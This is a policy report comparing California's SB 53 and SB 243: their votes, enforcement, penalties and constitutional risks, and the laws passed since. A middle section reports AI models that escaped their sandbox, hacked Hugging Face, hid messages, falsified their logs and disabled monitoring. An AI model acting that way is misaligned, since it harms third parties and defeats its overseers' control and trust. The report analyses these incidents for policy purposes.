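The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59 to 1 on 10 September and SB 53 by 59 to 7 two days later. The roll calls in the California Legislature's floor analysis of SB 243 and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) show how many of the same members voted for both bills.

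| Assembly members | Yes on SB 243 | No on SB 243 | No vote on SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes on SB 53 | 52 | 0 | 7 |
| No on SB 53 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| No vote on SB 53 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

Fifty-two of the 80 members voted for both bills, and none voted for one and against the other. Party explains much of this overlap, since Democrats held a large majority, but two Republicans, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez, also voted for both. Carl DeMaio, a Republican from San Diego, was the only member to vote against both.

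The other six members who voted against SB 53, all Republicans, did not vote on SB 243. A bill needs 41 votes to pass the Assembly, so not voting has the same effect as voting no, but it spares a member from having to defend a vote against a bill about children and suicide. Some of the six may have been absent, but the pattern suggests that SB 243 was more awkward to oppose in public.

Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the strictest bill on children's chatbots, also presented SB 53, the bill on catastrophic risk, on the Assembly floor and saw it through its last vote there. Her role in both suggests that the two causes did not have separate champions.

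LegiScan records final Senate votes of 29 to 8 for SB 53 and 33 to 3 for SB 243. The Senate has 40 members, so between 22 and 29 senators voted for both bills.

In September SB 53 drew more than twice as many votes against it in the Senate as SB 243 did. The Senate's earlier votes showed the opposite pattern, but SB 53 was then a much smaller bill, because Wiener had not yet added the main duties on frontier developers. It passed the Senate by 37 to 0 on 28 May, and six days later five of the senators who had voted for it (Marie Alvarado-Gil, Steven Choi, Shannon Grove, Brian Jones and Tony Strickland) voted against SB 243.

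## How is each law enforced, and what can a violation cost?

Only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only large frontier developers have to pay them. People injured by a violation of SB 243 enforce that law themselves by suing. The penalty under SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, but SB 243 sets no maximum, so a chatbot operator could in theory owe far more than a frontier developer that ignores its own plan for preventing a catastrophe.

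### Penalties under SB 53

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can face a penalty if it does not publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own frontier AI framework. The amount depends on the violation's severity.

The $1 million maximum penalty is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large", or about 17.5 hours of sales. Dogwood, the invented startup, belongs to a group that takes in $40 billion a year, or $1 million about every 13 minutes. If finishing a promised safety test would delay a profitable model by a week, Dogwood might save money by skipping the test and paying the penalty.

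The maximum applies to each violation, but SB 53 doesn't say how to count violations. If a framework omits three of the ten required subjects, the Attorney General could allege three violations, and the company could reply that it published one defective document. The count has a limited financial effect, because even ten maximum penalties would equal only 2% of revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold. A public lawsuit accusing a company of lying about catastrophic risk would probably worry it more than the fine.

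The penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it, so the Attorney General could not rely on that section to make a company withdraw a model.

Cedar, the hypothetical small startup, faces no SB 53 penalty even if it hides a critical safety incident. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, so a prosecutor might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that claim.

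Cedar's safety staff have a clearer remedy, because the right to sue over retaliation applies to small frontier developers too. If Cedar dismissed a safety tester for writing to the Attorney General, she could seek temporary relief from a judge by showing reasonable cause to believe that Cedar had broken the law. The judge would have to consider whether her dismissal might discourage her colleagues from speaking up. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted that the bill did not clearly assign enforcement of the whistleblower rules to anyone, though it expected some cases to reach the state's Labor Commissioner.

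### Who can sue under SB 243

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a person who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, damages, and reasonable lawyers' fees and costs. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Few lawyers would take a $1,000 claim if they could not also recover fees. The right to sue belongs to "a person", not only to a user, so a parent could argue that a violation involving a child injured the parent too.

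Injury in fact means harm that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. In a July 2025 analysis, Assembly Judiciary Committee staff gave self-harm, a worsened mental illness and a diagnosable psychological injury as examples. The plaintiff must also show that the violation caused the injury. If Maya, the invented 15-year-old, never got the break reminder she was owed and was only tired the next day, she would probably have no case. If the operator had no suicide protocol, and Maya wrote that she wanted to die and then harmed herself, the injury would be obvious, but the operator could still argue that a crisis referral would not have changed what she did.

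Staff expected actual damages to exceed $1,000 in almost any successful case. If they are right, the minimum will matter mostly for injuries that are hard to price, such as weeks of severe anxiety without a medical bill.

TechNet and its allies wanted the Attorney General to enforce SB 243, arguing that private lawsuits tend to end in confidential settlements. This is a good objection because the law leaves important terms undefined, and other operators cannot learn from settlements that are kept secret. Padilla answered in the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025) that this harm needed its own remedy, even though he thought the state courts were "on the verge of collapse".

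### How large the damages could be

If 100,000 users each proved one violation of SB 243, the operator would owe at least $100 million, the same as 100 maximum penalties under SB 53. Sums like this are why the Future of Privacy Forum drew attention to SB 243's potential for large damage claims.

The total depends heavily on how courts count violations. Suppose a software fault stops the three-hour reminders for a month, and a teenager talks to the chatbot for four hours every day. A court might count 30 missed reminders or one continuing failure. Violations of the suicide protocol requirement are also hard to count. An operator without a protocol has arguably committed a single violation, but SB 243 forbids that operator to let its chatbot engage with users at all, so a plaintiff could argue that every conversation is a separate violation.

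| Users who prove an injury | Violations counted for each | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | $3 billion |
| 100,000 | 1 | $100 million |
| 1,000 | 30 | $30 million |
| 1,000 | 1 | $1 million |

The lower rows are more realistic. A missing protocol affects every user in the same way, but whether it injured someone depends on that person's history and what they wrote. This makes it difficult to combine thousands of claims in one class action. Many technology companies' terms of service also require individual arbitration, which could reduce the total further if courts enforced those terms.

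A single very serious case may be the larger danger for an operator. Actual damages for one death could reach millions of dollars, and the family could add claims under other laws.

Even a two-person startup with 300 injured users would owe at least $300,000, whereas SB 53 spares a developer like Cedar from penalties altogether.

### What the enforcers can see

The Attorney General enforces SB 53, but most of the confidential information goes to Cal OES. Cal OES can choose to pass incident reports to other state agencies, the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. Before doing so, it must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

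The provision on sharing doesn't mention the summaries of risk from internal use. The Attorney General could therefore be responsible for penalising a company that never sent a summary, but not routinely learn that it was missing. He does receive covered employees' reports directly and, like anyone else, can compare a company's published framework with its transparency reports.

The exemption from California's public records law covers incident reports, employees' reports and internal-use summaries, because the Legislature feared that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could still use, but it has no end date, so it also covers reports of weaknesses the company fixed years ago. A researcher who suspects that a company concealed an incident can tell Cal OES or the Attorney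 General, but cannot inspect the reports or sue for a penalty.

Someone suing under SB 243 often starts with better evidence, because the user may still have the conversation. The plaintiff can compare it with the operator's published protocol and ask the court to order the operator to hand over records, such as whether its system flagged a message. The public data due after July 2027 will help less, since a yearly total of crisis referrals does not show what happened to one person. But enforcement through private lawsuits depends on injured people or their families knowing about the law and being willing to sue, perhaps soon after a death.

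### Staff and money

The California Department of Justice, which the Attorney General leads, told legislators in 2025 that enforcing SB 53 would take eight staff and about $2 million a year, and that it could not do the work without extra money. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) shows the department receiving eight positions, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year afterwards.

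The department's estimate included reviewing incident reports, a job that legislators later moved to Cal OES. In theory, its eight staff should therefore have more time for investigations.

Cal OES received two positions and $618,000 a year for SB 53. Legislators had no estimate of this cost when they voted. The bill's fiscal analysis omitted it because of late amendments, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

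Two people can probably handle quarterly summaries from a handful of companies, but they would probably struggle to judge whether a company has properly tested its model's ability to help make a biological weapon. This funding also started on 1 July, when California's budget year begins, six months after the companies' duties took effect.

SB 243 costs state agencies much less. Senate staff had warned of unknown and possibly significant costs to the public health department, but according to the California Legislature's August 2025 analysis, the department expected to handle the annual reports with existing staff. In early 2026, the Department of Justice requested about $595,000 and two positions to enforce a law on social media warning labels under its existing authority, but it requested no new enforcement money for SB 243. The Attorney General may have similar general powers over chatbot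 operators, but the state did not set aside money for using them.

The main public cost of SB 243 falls on the courts. The California Legislature's final analysis puts an eight-hour court day at about $10,500, so a 15-day trial would cost around $157,500. Injured people and their lawyers have to pay for the investigation themselves and hope to recover the cost if they win.

### Free-speech objections

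Both laws could face challenges under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the result often depends on which of three tests a court applies.

Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few laws survive it. For commercial speech, such as advertising, courts often use an intermediate test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, called *Zauderer* after a 1985 Supreme Court case, allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

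The closest recent ruling concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged the law on free-speech and other constitutional grounds, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

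The ruling was only a partial victory for California. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they could help people compare AI models, but he applied the intermediate test instead of *Zauderer*. He also wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. There, the state defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

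Bernal's reasoning would help California defend much of SB 53. A transparency report accompanies a model's release, and facts such as the model's release date and supported languages are hardly controversial. *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the 2024 decision against California's social media reporting law, also gives the frameworks some support, because the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

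The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to legal challenge. In another case Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, objecting that companies had to give opinions about harmful content. SB 53 also requires judgments about a disputed risk. California could reply that help with building a weapon is very different from lawful content that some people consider harmful, and that a developer remains free to report that it found little risk. This reply seems good, but it might not persuade a court that treats any scientific disagreement as controversy. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate partly because scientists disagreed about the risk.

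The Ninth Circuit's more recent ruling on climate disclosure is another warning for California. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let the state require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked mandatory reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A court wary of compulsory statements about financial risk may also be wary of those about catastrophic risk.

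SB 243's notice telling adults that a chatbot is artificial should be easier to defend, because it corrects a misleading impression and so fits even a narrow reading of *Zauderer* that covers only disclosures meant to prevent deception. The notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors is more vulnerable, because it makes every operator publish a warning that some will dispute, though its cautious wording may help.

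The suicide protocol raises a different problem because it restricts what a chatbot can produce. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which thought the July version of the bill was too vague, accepted that California probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide. But the rule on suicide content added in the final law could be read broadly enough to cover a discussion of *Romeo and Juliet*. A court could avoid this by reading the rule to cover only content that encourages or assists self-harm. Courts also have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

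Legislators reduced the risk to SB 243's annual reports by dropping the counts of conversations about suicide. A count of an operator's own crisis referrals is closer to an ordinary business record.

Both laws are severable, so if a court struck down one provision, the rest could remain in force. SB 53 could lose its requirement to publish risk assessments and still keep its incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Losing the suicide protocol would weaken SB 243 much more, because adults would have little protection left beyond notices.

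## What did the OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face reveal about SB 53?

On 10 August 2026, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had presented the bill on the Assembly floor, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. State officials said SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the break-in to them.

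### Compliance before the intrusion

The major developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, so outsiders could read their promises, but it was harder to check whether the companies kept them.

In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without special safeguards. The framework requires those safeguards for models classed as capable enough to facilitate serious cyber harm, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had in effect classed this model that way.

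OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that could also act on its own over long periods. Its tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

If that defence works, a company can settle a dispute about its promise by explaining afterwards what it meant. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a framework, so a court would have to decide whether the ordinary meaning of the company's words binds it. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case. In December 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

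Companies also loosened their promises openly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that had supported SB 53. The review found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain red lines. SB 53 does not forbid this, even when the promise is in a company's framework, as long as the company publishes and justifies the change.

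### The intrusion and the four definitions

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing products, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

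OpenAI had to report the intrusion to Cal OES only if it was a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm.

| Kind of critical safety incident | The Hugging Face intrusion | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | The models reached customer datasets and injured nobody | No |
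| A catastrophic risk that materialises and causes harm | The models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but the damage was far below $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but they injured nobody | No |
| Deception of the developer that subverts its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The models concealed some of their activity; the level of risk is disputed | Arguable |

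The models did two of the things that SB 53 associates with catastrophe: they attacked another company without human oversight and evaded their developer's control. The incident fell short of a catastrophe only in the scale of the harm. If the same models had disrupted a hospital's computers and a patient had died as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control, even though its own failure would have been no worse. Whether a developer must report such a failure therefore depends partly on which computers its models reach.

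The definition based on deception is the only one that could plausibly have applied. It has three conditions.

The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the models had hidden anything or had simply used every available means to finish their task. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR said the models had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying records that a developer relies on is deception by almost any definition, so the intrusion now seems to meet this condition.

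The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion arguably meets this condition, because the test was not designed to produce an unexpected attack on a real company. KQED read the law's exclusion for such evaluations too broadly when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. If the exclusion covered every evaluation, a developer would rarely have to report deception by a model it was still testing.

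The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, since an intrusion with little financial damage and no injuries is far less serious than one that kills dozens of people. But models that escape, attack a third party and falsify their logs have shown that several safeguards can fail at once. OpenAI could argue that the models were no more dangerous after the intrusion than before it. That argument is weak, because the incident only has to demonstrate the risk, and it can do so by revealing a danger that already existed. Still, SB 53 does not specify what the risk should be compared with, so a court could rule either way.

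Cal OES took the narrower view. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told the August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 does not require companies to report "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company." That is true, but it does not address the argument about deception. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings. The 15-day deadline runs from a developer's discovery of a critical safety incident, so evidence of falsified logs could have given OpenAI a reason to reconsider, even if it was right not to report in July.

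### Why the reporting rule works badly

Arnold and Llerena make a broader criticism that applies whoever is right about July. To decide whether it must report an incident, a developer has to work out whether its model deceived it and whether the risk of catastrophe has grown, but an incident report should help the government answer those same questions. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI laws use the same four definitions, so they have the same problem.

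Even if the incident had been reportable, SB 53 would have required only a few basic facts. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, and whether similar events had given it earlier warning. They recommend that states require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and give an agency the power to investigate incidents and update the reporting rules.

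A wider duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that tests and monitors its models carefully will find more to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for risk assessments, along with reports that companies can anonymise and combine. This seems a sensible way to reduce the problem, although minimum requirements would go further than SB 53, which lets companies choose their own methods.

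SB 53 already gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, because it sets no reporting deadline for incidents they haven't discovered and no minimum standard for monitoring. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

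Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53's reporting rule did not cover these incidents either. KQED warned in July that a company's silence did not mean it had no such incidents, since companies did not have to disclose them to the public.

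### Whether OpenAI broke another part of SB 53

An incident that a company does not have to report can still reveal a violation of SB 53. OpenAI has to keep the promises in its framework, including those about internal use of its models. For example, a company whose framework promised continuous staff monitoring of every dangerous test would break the law if it left one unwatched over a weekend, even if nothing went wrong with the models.

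Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. If OpenAI's framework contained that assurance, the alleged failures would probably violate SB 53. If the assurance appeared elsewhere, it could still be a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI could respond that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time. That defence might succeed if OpenAI missed warning signs, but it would be much weaker if the company saw them and carried on.

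The outside investigation was not designed to settle this. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". A case based on OpenAI's framework would need evidence about those failures.

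OpenAI may have warned Cal OES about the danger of an escape in its confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The public cannot find out whether it did, and OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report on the unreleased model involved in the attack.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. The cover page of his complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, since a violation of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

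The older laws carry smaller penalties than SB 53 but allow broader remedies. Xinhua reports that Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, so he would have to prove 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum penalty for one. He is also asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and give up any profits from them, and SB 53's penalty section doesn't provide for either. A public nuisance claim also avoids the argument over the four definitions, because Bonta can try to show that OpenAI endangered the public without proving that anybody was injured.

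Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control more than 80 times of agents it was testing, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. If the figures are right, an investigation under older law revealed far more about OpenAI's loss of control than SB 53's reporting system had told the public. But some of the incidents may have been minor, and the count uses the Attorney General's definition of lost control.

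OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta support his first point, but they do not address the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, which a court has yet to decide.

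### Wiener's criticism

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, and that he had worked hard with Newsom to produce a bill the governor would sign. By September he was arguing that the state had needed his earlier bill, SB 1047. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he told Mission Local, adding that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

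He is probably right. SB 1047's final text would have required a report within 72 hours if a model autonomously did something that no user had requested, or if its developer's controls failed critically, even if no one was injured. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made much the same argument about risk that it can make under SB 53.

SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which Calvin thinks could have helped prevent incidents of this kind. Legislators removed an audit rule from SB 53 too, but it would not have taken effect until 2030, so keeping it would not have required an audit of OpenAI in 2026.

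Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, rejected the criticism, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires a yearly review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review does not have to cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

Wiener was running for Congress when he made these comments and had an interest in appearing to have been right all along. But he had also received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so criticizing OpenAI's conduct carried some political risk.

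### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

OpenAI proposed that the law cover frontier models while companies are still training or evaluating them. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

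This would address one of SB 53's main weaknesses, because a developer could no longer remain ignorant of an escape by not looking for it. The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but not a model that deceives or disables its developer's monitoring without attacking anyone else. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed a case like this in October, in which agents working inside the company were able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A law that used OpenAI's wording would treat the attack on an outsider as serious but might miss the loss of oversight that made it possible.

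Critics also suspected OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who argued that monitoring costs would form a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura's objection is more credible because his company specialises in AI control systems and might gain customers from compulsory monitoring. OpenAI had made a similar argument in 2025, when it told Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but that "early-stage teams often cannot".

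OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". How much the monitoring duty would hurt rivals depends on which developers it covers. If it applied only to large frontier developers, a company like Cedar, the invented startup with $80 million in revenue, would be exempt. If it applied to every frontier developer, Cedar might have to spend a large part of its budget on monitoring. But Cedar's models could break into another company's systems just as OpenAI's did, so a full exemption for startups would leave some of the danger in place. Kimura accepted that the proposal could both benefit OpenAI and be necessary.

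The proposal arrived in the last days of the legislative session, too late for legislators to examine it properly. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in this way if California did not require it.

### Audits, shutdown powers and "speed limits"

California responded with two audit laws, which Newsom signed in September, and a later executive order (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In December, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would go further than any of these.

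| Measure | What it would change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Creates government-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations, that developers can choose to use | Law; criteria for approving them due by 1 May 2027 |
| AB 1405 | Makes anyone who audits AI join a state registry and meet standards for independence and reporting | Law; registry starts in 2029 |
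| Executive Order N-9-26 | Tells agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and recommend stronger rules | Signed 18 September; the administration published recommendations in November |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Limits the computing power that leading laboratories devote to self-improving AI; requires monthly reports that outsiders verify | Introduced 7 December; no votes yet |

Neither audit law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an earlier audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the developer's liability. A cautious company might pay for an audit to show a court that it took care, but one that expects bad results or thinks a lawsuit is unlikely can decline.

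AB 1405 deals with the quality of audits. An auditor that depends on a company for access has a reason to accept the company's limits on what it may examine, as METR and Redwood Research did. Standards for independence and reporting could help, but only if they stop companies from excluding the most important questions. Together, the two laws may help create the qualified auditors that California lacked when legislators debated SB 53, but they would not have changed anything in July 2026.

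Newsom's executive order could not impose the missing requirements on companies by itself. It asked agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors embedded in companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The administration's November recommendations covered most of these topics and would be a major change from SB 53, but the Legislature would have to turn them into law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign any resulting bill. As Moses notes, a California law usually takes effect the January after it passes, so one passed in 2027 would take effect in 2028. Legislators could make it effective sooner by a two-thirds vote.

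In the meantime, agencies can still decide how to apply SB 53. Ziosi and co-authors name two choices that will matter: how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how the state sorts the incident information it receives. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, has since joined Cal OES. Agencies could also read the definition of deception generously, which would need no new law.

Besides requiring information, Becker's bill would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Focal News reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power a company could use for this work and make the company wait before using a new model internally to train others. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these "speed limits". Bonta, Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring the bill, and the last two also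 sponsored SB 53.

The monthly reports would have been more useful in July than the caps, because OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not using them to build successors. Companies would have to publish how much computing power they use for safety work and for new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The reports would cover each company's most advanced models, perhaps including unreleased ones.

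A company could also get around a cap on the share of its computing power used for self-improvement by adding more computers. Under a 10% cap, doubling its total number of computers would let it double that work. The waiting period would be harder to avoid this way, because it would apply however many computers the company owned.

On the day Becker introduced the bill, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) described a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. A temporary ban would be stricter than a cap, and it is unclear how the package relates to Becker's bill.

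Becker said his bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them. The cost of the independent evaluations is also undecided. Cal OES, which received two positions for its work on SB 53, would have to review the cap and the waiting period every three months. To do that well, it would need staff who understand how the laboratories train their models and can judge whether a limit is slowing dangerous work or moving it elsewhere.

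## How has SB 243 worked, and why did California pass a stricter law a year later?

No study has isolated the effect of SB 243, and operators do not have to send the state any figures until July 2027. California passed a stricter law, SB 1119, without waiting for those figures, and Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, it requires operators either to determine which users are children or to protect every user as they would a child. It also restores the independent audits that legislators had cut from SB 243, but only for chatbots that children use.

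### What operators changed

Some operators wrote their protocols because of SB 243. Matchwell, a small company that offers chatbots called Digital Twins, labeled its *Safety Protocols* (2025) "California SB 243 companion chatbot compliance," and the protocols took effect on the same day as the law. Inflection AI last updated its protocol for Pi ten days earlier.

The companies respond differently to users in distress. If Matchwell detects signs of self-harm, it blocks the chatbot's reply and shows crisis numbers. Claude keeps responding while Anthropic displays a crisis banner. The banner also appears when a user wants to help someone else or is writing fiction about suicide. Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for AI companies, warned in May that chatbots detect and respond to such risks in different and often opaque ways. These differences will make the yearly referral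 counts hard to compare, since a company that shows its banner to fiction writers may report more referrals than one that doesn't.

All three companies say their chatbots are for adults. SB 243 places almost no burden on them for saying so, because an operator owes the extra duties only to users it knows are minors.

OpenAI went further than SB 243 requires. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on 20 January, describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the age the user gives, how long the account has existed, when the user is active and how their use changes over time. If it estimates that the user is a minor, ChatGPT restricts sexual, romantic and violent role-play, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the restrictions, and an adult can remove them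 by confirming their age with a selfie. The announcement does not mention SB 243 or give an error rate.

Companies made other changes before SB 243 took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, before the Legislature passed the bill, and Character.AI said in October that it would bar users under 18. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes such steps as responses to lawsuits and growing concern about children. SB 243 may have added to the pressure, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

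### Tests of crisis responses

In a test published in March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) sent Claude messages that signalled a crisis or self-harm. Claude gave the crisis referral that SB 243 requires, including a way to call or text the 988 suicide hotline from within the app, and kept to this response when testers pushed back or changed the subject. Common Sense Media still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, because a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere.

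A test of one chatbot after the law took effect can't show what the law changed. Researchers would have needed to send the same messages to the same chatbots before and after 1 January 2026. Even then, it would have been hard to separate the law's effects from those of the lawsuits. Other states would also make a poor comparison, because OpenAI, for example, introduced age prediction well beyond California.

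The annual reports will help a little. State officials said in a notice in AACYF's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* that the public health department would use the reports to track what guidance chatbots give and how often, and to recommend further policies.

### Lawsuits

SB 243 lets injured people sue, but the best-known chatbot lawsuits are based on other law. In July 2026 the Assembly committee's staff listed eight incidents in which a chatbot had allegedly contributed to self-harm or violence involving teenagers or young adults. Seven happened before SB 243 took effect, and the eighth was a mass shooting in Canada, so none seems to support a plausible claim under it. Their analysis mentions no lawsuit brought under SB 243.

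That is weak evidence that operators are complying. A claim under SB 243 needs a violation in 2026 or later, so even the first plaintiffs would have had less than a year to sue and get a ruling.

A Florida judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in the wrongful-death case over Sewell Setzer and let the case proceed under product liability law, which holds companies responsible for defective products. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death. The ruling may encourage other families, but California courts don't have to follow it.

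### From SB 300 to a joint bill

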